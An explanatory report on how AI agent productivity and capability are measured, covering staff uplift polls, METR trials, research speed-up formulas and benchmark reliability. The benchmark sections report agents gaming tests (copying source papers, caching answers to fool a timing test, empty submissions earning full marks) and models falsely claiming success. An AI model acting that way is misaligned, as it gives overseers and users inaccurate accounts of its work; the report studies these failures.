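Companies that test driverless cars in California have for years had to record a similar measure, called disengagements, under a section of the California Code of Regulations titled *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*. As of 2024, the section defined a disengagement as switching off the self-driving mode because the technology had failed or because safe operation required it. This definition is more precise than anything in OpenAI's September post, since it excludes cases where a test driver takes the wheel only because the trip is over. The companies also reported how far they had driven, so anyone could calculate a rate per mile, which combines long and short journeys fairly. The equivalent for agents would be interventions per hour of estimated human work.

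Disengagement counts are self-reported, and the company decides whether safety required the driver to take over. If it tells its drivers to step in at the first sign of trouble, it will report more disengagements than a careless competitor with the same software. A mile on a quiet suburban road also counts as much as a mile in a crowded city centre, so a company can improve its rate by choosing easier streets.

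The reports also leave out some of the driving. According to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, companies drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to 30 November 2025. That total excludes simulation, and companies don't have to report disengagements for cars operated under a deployment permit, which regular service requires. When a company moves its most reliable cars from testing into service, those cars drop out of the count and its published rate may get worse.

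The department later proposed replacing disengagement reports with metrics that would give a more precise picture of safety, including the notices police officers issue when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. TTNews' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* described a December draft of the rules as replacing annual disengagement reports with incident reports. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that the department adopted its new regulations on 28 April 2026. They presumably include this change.

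In customer service, the nearest equivalent is the escalation rate, the share of conversations an AI agent passes to a human employee. It has the same ambiguity as an intervention rate. A low value can mean that the agent solves customers' problems, or that the company has made it hard to reach a person. Customers who give up and leave don't count as escalations, even though the agent failed them.

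One index of customer-service agents reports an escalation rate of 32%, but it covers only firms that kept their agents running. It leaves out firms that switched theirs off, perhaps because too many customers needed a person. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. If 30 of 100 equally busy firms had dropped agents that escalated 70% of conversations, and the other 70 firms had a rate of 32%, the rate for all 100 would be 43%. The bias runs the other way in California, where the best cars are probably the ones that leave the count.

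Something similar can happen inside a single company. A researcher at OpenAI who has twice watched an agent fail at a certain kind of job may stop giving it that job. Later figures leave out the failures and interventions that job would have produced, so the success rate and the intervention rate both improve even though the agent is no more capable.

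## From staff estimates and code volume to research speed

Agent hours and intervention rates don't show how much more people get done by using agents. As evidence on this, Anthropic has published counts of the code its staff produce and the staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's programmers merged (accepted into the shared codebase) eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period. The essay gives that period as 2024 in one passage and as 2021 to 2025 in another. A baseline that includes 2025 would be somewhat higher, because output per person was flat until the end of 2024 and then began to climb.

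The staff estimates are less stable. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that in February the median answer was that Claude Opus 4.6 made people twice as productive. In March, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with a newer model, Mythos Preview, as without any AI. By October, informal polls on Slack put the gain at about twelvefold for people using the company's most capable internal model. The Indian Express gives twelvefold as the average answer, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives it as the upper end.

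These answers can't be read as a trend, because fewer than 20 people took part in the February survey and the October figure covers only those with the best model. Infobae reports that METR considered the October polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into answering and because individual gains are not the same as company-wide gains.

Anthropic also discounts its own numbers. It wrote that eight times the code is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. It expected the true gain in March to be somewhat less than fourfold, though it found the general claim plausible. In the November statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

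Apart from the twofold gain in February, these multiples are well above METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. All of these figures can still be roughly right. An agent may save a researcher a lot of time on one task, but that task is only part of her job, so her useful output rises by a smaller factor, called researcher uplift. The company's research as a whole speeds up even less because it also depends on computing power.

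A large speedup on some tasks can produce a much smaller speedup on the whole job. Suppose AI makes half of a researcher's work twelve times faster and doesn't change the other half. She now finishes the same work in 54% of the time, which makes her 1.85 times as fast. Even if the first half took no time, she would only be twice as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic saw an example of it when its agents produced more code and human review of that code became a new bottleneck.

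### Faster work and more valuable work

People also use AI for things they would otherwise not have done. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends a tenth of the working week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. AI doesn't speed up the rest of the researcher's work. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9 weeks, so the researcher can truthfully report working 3.9 times as fast, even though the website may be worth very little to the project.

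Anthropic's essay describes a real case of this kind. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's API a thousandfold. The programmer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were clearly useful, but Anthropic lists them among the work that wouldn't have happened otherwise. Presumably they were worth less to the company than four years of a programmer's time, or someone would already have been working on them.

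METR tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. To measure speed, it asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. To measure value, it asked questions such as how long they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, or how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the question.

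Anthropic's March poll asked about the kinds of projects people would have worked on regardless, which should exclude the website. METR doubts that such wording is enough. It has the impression that people commonly think in terms of speed whatever the question, and it guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys consider how long their current tasks would take without AI.

Even the value answers may be too high. Seven people in METR's survey claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both were overstating. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR weakly leans towards thinking that they knew about earlier research on overestimates and adjusted for it, but says they may have adjusted too far. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also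 be unusual in ways that nobody can measure.

Large time savings on single tasks are still credible. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff ran in January. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced programmer without AI, and METR compared this with the time people spent. The savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. A programmer near the top of that range might sincerely answer "twelve times" in a Slack poll, although the calculation covers only the tasks given to Claude Code, not the rest of the week's work.

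### Beliefs checked against the clock

The best-known test of such beliefs is a METR study from early 2025, which used AI tools that are now long out of date. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source programmers, who listed tasks they planned to do, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

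The slowdown is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The programmers' mistaken beliefs are more relevant, because they had just done the work and still thought AI had made them faster. When METR wrote up its 2026 survey, it knew of no other study that had compared beliefs with measured results for the same people and quantity. Sixteen people are a small sample to generalize from, and some of the error may have come from inexperience with AI tools, a problem that Anthropic's staff do not have.

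METR began a larger repeat in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. By early 2026 it had concluded that the data were unreliable, mainly because AI had become too useful to give up (METR, 2026). More programmers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour made it easier to refuse. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting anything that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

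Suppose AI speeds up half of a programmer's tasks tenfold and has no effect on the others. If she submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will find no effect.

Measuring time became harder too. Programmers often work on something else while waiting for an agent, and some participants found it difficult to say how long each task had taken. Others left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned without it.

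In the raw results, time fell by 18% for the returning programmers (with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include no effect. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, since the missing people and tasks were likely to benefit most. That seems right, but the trial can't show how much larger.

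Researchers can avoid asking anyone to work without AI by comparing two models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, participants had eight hours to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a model (gives an existing model further training). METR randomly gave each participant either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Since everyone worked on the same task, nobody could withhold the tasks that suited AI best. However, the result doesn't show how much either model helps compared with working without AI. It also comes from a single task with an easily measured score, unlike much of research.

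### A survey of sixteen staff

Polls about productivity tend to make AI look more useful than it is, but another Anthropic survey may have had the opposite bias. It asked 16 staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Their answers were the main evidence for the company's argument about the risk from automated research. In May 2026, METR found that argument inadequately supported.

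METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists problems with the staff survey. The lowest probability staff could choose was "less than 50%", so their answers would have looked the same whether all 16 thought the chance was 49% or all 16 thought it was zero. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the label on the key question referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought both might nudge people towards answers that made the model look less capable.

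Five of the 16 initially chose a higher probability. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they had meant. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think anyone had applied strong pressure. However, following up only on the worrying answers could lower their number but not raise it.

Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. This was inaccurate, because only four of the five had settled on "less than 50%" and the fifth never gave a direct answer. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question, and it counted the missing answer as a no. METR classed this as a significant issue in its original review but dropped it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%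 and one did not say.

One answer out of 16 would not have changed METR's view of the risk. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence. For example, in months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating an important field of research. For later surveys, METR recommended more respondents, neutral wording and an option such as "less than 1%".

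### What eight times the code implies

Counting code at least avoids asking people to judge themselves. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's eightfold figure to estimate researcher uplift. His tool was a production function, an equation that economists use to relate output to the inputs that go into it. He treated research as having two inputs, code and everything else (thinking, writing, running experiments, talking to colleagues), and began with the most common equation, known as Cobb-Douglas:

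research output = code^b × other work^(1 − b)

Here b is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Suppose the amount of code grows by a factor M and the amount of other work stays the same. Dividing the new output by the old one cancels the second term and leaves:

uplift = M^b

With M = 8 and b = 0.5, uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83. The exponent builds in diminishing returns, so doubling the code raises research output by only 41%, and doubling the output takes four times as much code.

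Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he is quite unsure of it. The choice matters a lot, because the same formula gives an uplift of 2 if researchers used to spend a third of their time coding and 4 if they spent two thirds.

The result of 2.83 is above the ceiling of two in the earlier example, where AI also affected only half of the work. That example assumed the researcher did the same things as before, only faster. Kwa's equation also allows her to replace other effort with code, which AI makes quick to write. For instance, she might write ten versions of an experiment and run them all instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

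Nobody knows how well code can replace other kinds of research work, so Kwa also tried a more general equation in which this can vary. Over the range he considers most realistic, uplift stayed between 2.75 and 2.91, so it depends little on how replaceable the other work is. If code is a poor replacement, researchers will have moved time from coding to other work, and AI must have made each remaining hour of coding about 23 times as productive to yield eight times the code. If code is a good replacement, they will have moved most of their time into coding, and AI need only have made each hour just under five times as productive.

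If code could not replace other work at all, the amount of code could at most double, because extra code would be useless without more of everything else. Kwa takes the eightfold rise as ruling this out. But he assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. Someone who believes that human judgement is the bottleneck could instead conclude from the same rise that most of the additional code does little for research.

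Kwa takes this possibility seriously. Writing code with AI can be fun, and people may do more of it than is useful. He has seen colleagues at METR produce code they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. AI may also speed up unimportant code more than important code. When he allowed for that, the estimated uplift fell to between 2.33 and 2.66.

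AI-written code can also be longer than human code that does the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, the ten programmers who completed tasks both with and without AI added more lines when they could use it (95% interval: 1.22 to 2.57 times as many). Kwa used a central value of 1.83, which he calls sketchy. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves about 4.4 times as much code, and the square root of that is 2.1. His version that separates important from unimportant code gives 1.84 to 2.08. At the ends of the interval, the simple formula gives 2.6 and 1.8.

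The timing of the growth makes him doubt that wordiness explains much more than this. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and the newer models do not seem much wordier than the older ones. This answers the worry about length well, but it does not address code that nobody needed, which people may well write more of as it gets easier to produce.

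Other errors would make 2.83 too low. Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code. If it also raised the output of other work by a factor of 1.3, uplift would be about 3.2. His overall central estimate is about 2.5, and he thinks a value below 2 is unlikely. He presents this as his own opinion and says that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

Some of his colleagues disagree. Nate Rush found a twofold uplift plausible but thought Kwa had drawn too much from a single measure. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than to eight. Kwa's simple formula then gives an uplift of 1.6. Rush was also more worried about whom the figure covers, because Anthropic averages over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, and some of them may work on products rather than research.

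Anthropic could check the facts in dispute. It could ask its researchers how they divide their time, and have people examine a random sample of merged changes to see how many affected any research. Until it does, a range of about 1.6 to 3 seems a fairer reading of the code figure than any single number.

### From one researcher to the whole company

A researcher who works 2.83 times as fast still has to wait for her experiments, and her company has only so many chips to run them on. To allow for this, Kwa borrowed a second formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

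research speed-up = uplift^0.55 × growth in computing power^0.45

Growth in computing power that AI did not cause should not count as AI's contribution, so the factor for computing power is 1. Raising 2.83 to the power of 0.55 gives a research speed-up of about 1.77.

The exponents are Greenblatt's judgement, and he acknowledges they are uncertain. He finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, and also 0.3 and 0.7. An uplift of 2.83 becomes a research speed-up of 2.1 with the first pair and 1.4 with the second.

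A result of 1.77 is roughly consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace of progress. Kwa points out that this is less reassuring than it sounds. By the same formula, research speed doubles only when researcher uplift reaches about 3.5, which he thinks would require AI to do more than 90% of the coding. A company could therefore automate most of its programming before it reached a threshold set at doubled research speed.

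Greenblatt had developed his formula in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research's response to the March poll. On one straightforward reading, a fourfold gain would mean that AI helped Anthropic as much as if every technical employee worked four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and when thinking. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely. If he came to believe it, he would cut his median forecast for AI that fully automates coding from four years away to about 1.3 years.

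His own low-confidence guess was an uplift of about 1.55. He believed that Anthropic employees who had thought about the question in detail had estimates closer to 1.5 than to 4. Todd writes that the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, had a similar estimate.

Greenblatt explains that a fourfold productivity gain can mean several things. Making every employee four times as fast is worth more than hiring four times as many, because a larger staff has to coordinate. Both are worth more than doing last week's tasks four times as fast as without AI, since some of those tasks were worth doing only because AI made them quick. Anthropic had published almost nothing about the questions it asked staff or how long they spent answering, so outsiders could not tell which meaning staff had in mind.

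Anthropic's reasoning made the fourfold figure harder to interpret. The company estimated that doubling its overall progress would take about ten times the uplift it was observing, or a fortyfold uplift. Greenblatt's formulas imply that an uplift of about 5.3 times would double progress, and that a fortyfold uplift would make progress more than five times as fast. Anthropic may have an unusual theory of how research works. Greenblatt also allowed for a simpler explanation, that the poll mostly captured a general impression and nobody meant "four times" as a measurement.

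His calculation includes one more step, because better research is only part of what improves AI models. He attributes about two thirds of progress to better methods and the remaining third to larger training runs, which faster researchers do nothing to enlarge:

pace of AI progress = 2/3 × research speed-up + 1/3

The table applies these formulas to the estimates so far, taking the staff polls at their word.

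| Starting point | Researcher uplift | Research speed-up | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack polls, October 2026 | 12 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Poll of 130 staff, March 2026 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Eight times the code | 2.83 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Same, corrected for wordiness | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Greenblatt's guess | 1.55 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The highest uplift in the table is nearly eight times the lowest, but the fastest pace of progress is only about two and a half times the slowest. Large disagreements about individual productivity therefore lead to smaller disagreements about the pace of AI progress.

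The sceptics may have discounted too much. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, well below METR's later estimate of 1.9. This does not show that the Slack polls were right or that Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 was wrong. That guess was about Mythos Preview in the spring, while METR's estimate includes stronger models that Anthropic trained over the summer and autumn.

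## Benchmark scores reported by developers and by outsiders

Anthropic's staff polls and OpenAI's figure of 3.1 have no outside figures to compare them with. Benchmarks allow a comparison, because a developer and an outsider can test the same model on the same tasks and each publish a score. The two scores often differ, and there are so many possible reasons that the scores alone don't show which is more accurate.

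### From a task to a score

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding agents, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python programs. According to Epoch AI, the agent gets a description of a problem and the code from before it was fixed, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). Automatic tests check whether the patch solves the problem without breaking the rest of the program.

An agent's benchmark score depends on more than the model. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of results from 30 agent benchmarks, defines an agent as a model plus a scaffold, the software that turns the model's text into actions, carries them out and returns the results. Whoever runs the test also decides how much computing power the agent may use, how many attempts it gets, how to check its work, and how to combine several checks into one result.

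The scaffold is among the most important of these choices for agents, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. OpenAI reported 76.3% for its model GPT-5.1 on SWE-bench Verified, but Epoch AI got 68% with its own scaffold. gu-log's 2026 blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* gives both figures and attributes the gap to the scaffold. Outside evaluators also change their scaffolds. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page notes a significant upgrade in February 2026, so scores from before and after it don't form a single series.

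An outsider's scaffold can also make a model look worse than it is. Future AGI, a software vendor, reports that the independent leaderboard HAL had underrated Claude Opus 4.5 on the benchmark CORE-Bench. The model did far better with Claude Code as its scaffold, especially after people corrected some grading errors by hand, and HAL's team declared the benchmark solved.

An agent that uses up its budget of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) halfway through a repair fails the task. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) allowed agents a weighted count of 500,000 tokens on SWE-bench Verified and a million on two other benchmarks. A developer that allows more may get a higher score from the same model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes experiments in which changing only the computing resources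 moved scores by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models.

Smaller settings affect scores even on simple question-and-answer tests. Depending on the configuration, one model scored from 74% to 80% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. In customer-service tests, another language model often plays the customer. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer.

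A tester who runs an agent several times on each task can choose which of several accurate scores to report. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 professional tasks. It passed 24 tasks (28%) at least once and 12 (14%) every time, and 19.3% of its individual attempts succeeded.

Testers may also leave tasks out. The Decoder reports that OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench tasks for two of its models, and Epoch AI uses 484. If an agent solves 70% of 477 tasks and would have failed the other 23, its score on the full set would be 67%.

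The scoring rule can matter more than any of this. Krsteski and colleagues took finished runs from three benchmarks that apply several checks to each task and scored each run in three ways.

| Benchmark | Runs that pass every check | Average share of checks passed | Runs that pass at least half the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarveyAI-Lab (legal work) | 0.2% | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 15.1% | 34.0% | 35.2% |
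| τ²-bench (customer service) | 80.0% | 89.2% | 98.5% |

HarveyAI-Lab has about 60 checks per task, so under the strictest rule an agent that passes 59 of them scores zero, the same as an agent that passes none. But the order of the agents hardly changed. The rank correlation between the first two rules was at least 0.975 on all three benchmarks, where 1 means an identical order. A developer and an outsider who use different rules could report very different scores and still agree on which model is better.

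*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compared two benchmarks in which agents make code run faster. The benchmarks ranked 9 of the 28 possible pairs among eight agents differently. Scoring the first benchmark's results by the second's rule raised that number to 11. With only 5 to 18 agents per benchmark, these findings may not hold elsewhere.

### When several organisations report a score

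*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of published scores. By June 2026 it covered 101,843 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the nearly 50,000 model–benchmark pairs, leaving about 900 pairs with results from more than one.

When only one party has reported a result, that party is often an outsider. For example, OpenAI reported only 27 of 213 results for GPT-5. Results that only the developer had reported were more common on agent benchmarks (15.1%) than on safety benchmarks (0.8%), so outside checks are scarcer for the abilities that most readers of agent statistics care about.

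To measure disagreement, Reuel and colleagues compared the highest and lowest scores for the same model, benchmark and metric:

spread = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ length of the scale

Of the 181 groups in which several organisations had reported the same metric, 94 (51.9%) were flagged for a spread above 5%, or five points on a scale from 0 to 100. Of the roughly 900 pairs overall, only 7.2% were flagged, presumably because most have no metric in common to compare.

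The 51.9% is not evidence that developers inflate their results, because Reuel and colleagues don't report how often the developer's score was higher. Some of the widest gaps are between outsiders. GPT-5's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% at LLM Stats to 98.9% at Artificial Analysis. For Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, Hugging Face reported 20.9% and Arcadia Impact 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two may have tested different models.

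Other gaps may come from comparing two different tests, because the team's software had matched only 77.4% of benchmark names correctly in a sample that the team checked by hand. The threshold also does not account for chance variation between runs, and a spread cannot shrink as more organisations report scores.

Explaining a gap between a developer's score and an outsider's requires knowing the settings behind each, and these are mostly missing. For 180 pairs of developer and outsider results, Reuel and colleagues looked for the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's output. On average, developers' database entries contained 0.0% of these settings and outsiders' entries contained 16.6%. The developers' figure may slightly understate what they reported, since a setting in a footnote of a developer's report might never reach the database. For agent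 benchmarks, neither group's entries recorded the limits on the agent's run.

There is more reason to doubt the tables in which developers compare their models with others. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 22 of them, developers copied some or all of the rival models' scores from other reports, while in eight they reran the rivals under one set-up. Eight of the 40 reports included some third-party evaluation. If a developer tunes the scaffold for its own model and copies its rivals' scores, its model will tend to score higher, even if every number in the table is accurate.

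Developers also choose which benchmarks to publish. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, in April 2026, it first reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond result to rule out errors in its set-up. It then compared the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report with others the report had not included. On CAISI's combined measure, the model was about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. An outsider who reruns only the tests a developer published can confirm every score and still not notice that the developer chose flattering ones.

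### Passes that do not hold up

Two testers can also agree on a score that is weaker evidence of performance than it seems. Sediqin and colleagues examined individual passes by five models on 108 professional tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, and by five models on all 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench, where agents use a computer's command line. They checked whether the benchmark's own grader still accepted the saved output, whether the answer could be traced to real work, whether the agent had reported its result truthfully, and whether the result was stable over five runs.

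On the 50 professional tasks that the team ran repeatedly, only 19 of 84 recorded passes met all four conditions (22.6%, with a 95% interval of 15.0% to 32.6%). On Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 did (42.2%, interval 35.2% to 49.5%). A major problem on the professional tasks was untraceable answers, in which an agent could write down a plausible value that happened to match the answer key, with no calculation or source behind it. Across the professional tasks that the team could regrade, 10 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21 passes were untraceable, compared with 1 of Claude Opus 5's 22. The main problem on Terminal-Bench was that 68 of the 180 passes did not hold over all five runs.

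This evidence does not justify cutting every benchmark score by three quarters. When the team repeated tasks, passes tended to get worse and failures tended to get better, and across all the repeated professional tasks the two changes nearly cancelled out. Instability therefore makes a single result unreliable but has little effect on the average. Untraceable answers, however, can only raise a score. The four conditions are also strict, and two of them rely partly on an AI judge. Applying only the other two would have left 34 of the 84 passes.

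On 97 professional tasks, Opus 5 wrongly claimed success 17 times and Sonnet 4.6 did so 55 times, although about half of Sonnet's false claims were exaggerations with no concrete defect behind them. Success rates that developers compute from their internal logs could be inflated by similar claims, since there may be no grader to check what the agent reports.

Agents sometimes pass benchmark tasks by using shortcuts that the designers left open. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for these shortcuts in 2,385 traces (step-by-step records of an agent's run) from 15 benchmarks. They counted a trace only if a shortcut existed, affected the result, and received credit from the grader. The share that counted ranged from zero to 67% across the benchmarks. It was highest on Frontier Science, where 331 of 494 successful runs counted, mostly because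 the agents had found the scientific paper behind the question and copied its solution. AutoLab was nearly as high, with 24 of 36, and no other benchmark exceeded 21.7%.

These aren't typical rates, since for five of the benchmarks the team examined only runs that already looked suspicious. Four of the five sets of traces with no shortcuts came from internal test suites, apparently those of Tencent, where several of the researchers work, so that part of the result is itself self-reported. The true numbers may be higher, though, because the AI judge missed 9 of 38 copied solutions in a sample that people had labelled.

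Shao and colleagues measured how much a shortcut raised a score by subtracting the score without it from the score with it. In the five cases where they had a suitable comparison, the difference was between 0.447 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest difference came from a benchmark that gave full marks to an empty submission. The smallest came from Frontier Science, where answers that closely followed the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others averaged 0.403. These five cases don't establish an average for all benchmarks, but they show that a shortcut can account for most of a score.

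Shortcuts can be hard to spot when the code looks normal. In one case the team constructed, a speed test used the same inputs for a warm-up and for the timed run. The agent's program stored its answers during the warm-up, so the test measured only how fast it could look them up. Storing results for later use is usually good programming, so only someone who knew how the timing worked would see the problem.

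### Faults that survive a rerun

An outsider who reruns a benchmark uses a different scaffold, budget and number of attempts from the developer's, but usually keeps the same tasks and grader, along with their faults. The Decoder describes a small model, IQuest-Coder, that beat much larger ones on SWE-bench because its test environment contained the history of changes made to the programs after the bugs were reported. An independent tester who used the same environment could have got the same inflated score. Caban cites a benchmark on which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks.

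OpenAI found serious faults in two leading coding benchmarks within a short time. In February 2026, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had abandoned that benchmark because of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the tasks or their solutions in training. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation after finding that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks were broken. A software-assisted review had flagged 200 tasks, and human reviewers had flagged 249.

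Broken tasks can distort a score in either direction. Some tests reject correct solutions because they require details that the instructions never mention, while others accept incomplete work. The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, where 30% of the tasks are broken. Even if they solved every sound task, they must also have passed about a third of the broken ones. The 80.3% could therefore be too high or too low, and rerunning the same tests would not show which.

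Even a sound test may check less than a user needs. In August 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the automatic tests. METR then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and found that none were usable as they were. The four that had passed the tests needed an estimated 26 more minutes of work on average, often because they lacked adequate tests or documentation.

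That study was small, covered one model, and used METR's own staff as reviewers. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026), four programmers who maintain three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of those. METR adjusted for this strictness by dividing each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%.

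After the adjustment, the reviewers' scores were still about 24 percentage points below the automatic ones, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to accept. A developer and an outsider who both relied on the automatic tests could have reported the same score without noticing this problem.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would usually revise a patch after review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, so the gap shouldn't be read as a fixed limit on what agents can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is well behind the agents of late 2026. METR also found weak evidence that the reviewers' scores were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant among only the models that had been the best of their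 time.

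## Independent measurements of agent capability and of research speed

A benchmark stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it, and scores on its harder replacement can't be compared with the old ones. To follow progress over several years, outsiders have to put easy and hard tests on one scale. METR does this by timing how long people take to complete each task, and Epoch AI does it by comparing how the same models score on many benchmarks.

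### METR's time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR built the first version in 2025. METR combined three sets of tasks and measured difficulty by the time skilled people needed. The easiest set had 66 one-step jobs that took a programmer between 1 and 30 seconds, and the hardest had research problems on which most experts could make progress in eight hours.

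METR then has an agent attempt the tasks and fits a curve to the results. Agents succeed at most short tasks and at fewer long ones, so the curve falls as tasks get longer. METR uses a logistic curve, which can be written like this:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply the success rate falls as t increases. When t equals h, the formula gives a success rate of one half.

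METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 4 hours and 49 minutes, but its 80% time horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Putting both values into the formula gives a k of about 0.58. The model should then succeed at 71% of tasks that take a person one hour, 43% of eight-hour tasks and 28% of 24-hour tasks. With a 50% horizon of "nearly five hours", it should therefore still fail at some much shorter tasks and succeed at some much longer ones. The 80% value was about the same as for older models, so most of the improvement was on longer tasks.

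The method works only while the task set contains enough tasks that the model fails. METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval is this wide because few of the tasks are long enough to challenge the model. In a hypothetical set with only five tasks longer than 16 hours, one more success or failure would change the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. The problem had already appeared with Opus 4.5, whose interval extended past 20 hours. METR thought this upper limit was probably noise from having too little data.

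Mythos Preview has therefore reached the ceiling of the task set, and the same tasks can't show how much better its successors are. The uncertainty is much smaller for shorter work. If Mythos Preview's curve is as shallow as Opus 4.5's, it should succeed at 55% of six-hour tasks with a time horizon of 8.5 hours, and at 79% with one of 55 hours. METR could raise the ceiling by adding longer tasks, but someone would have to spend days or weeks on each one to time it. METR has written that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

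### Time horizons beside developers' figures

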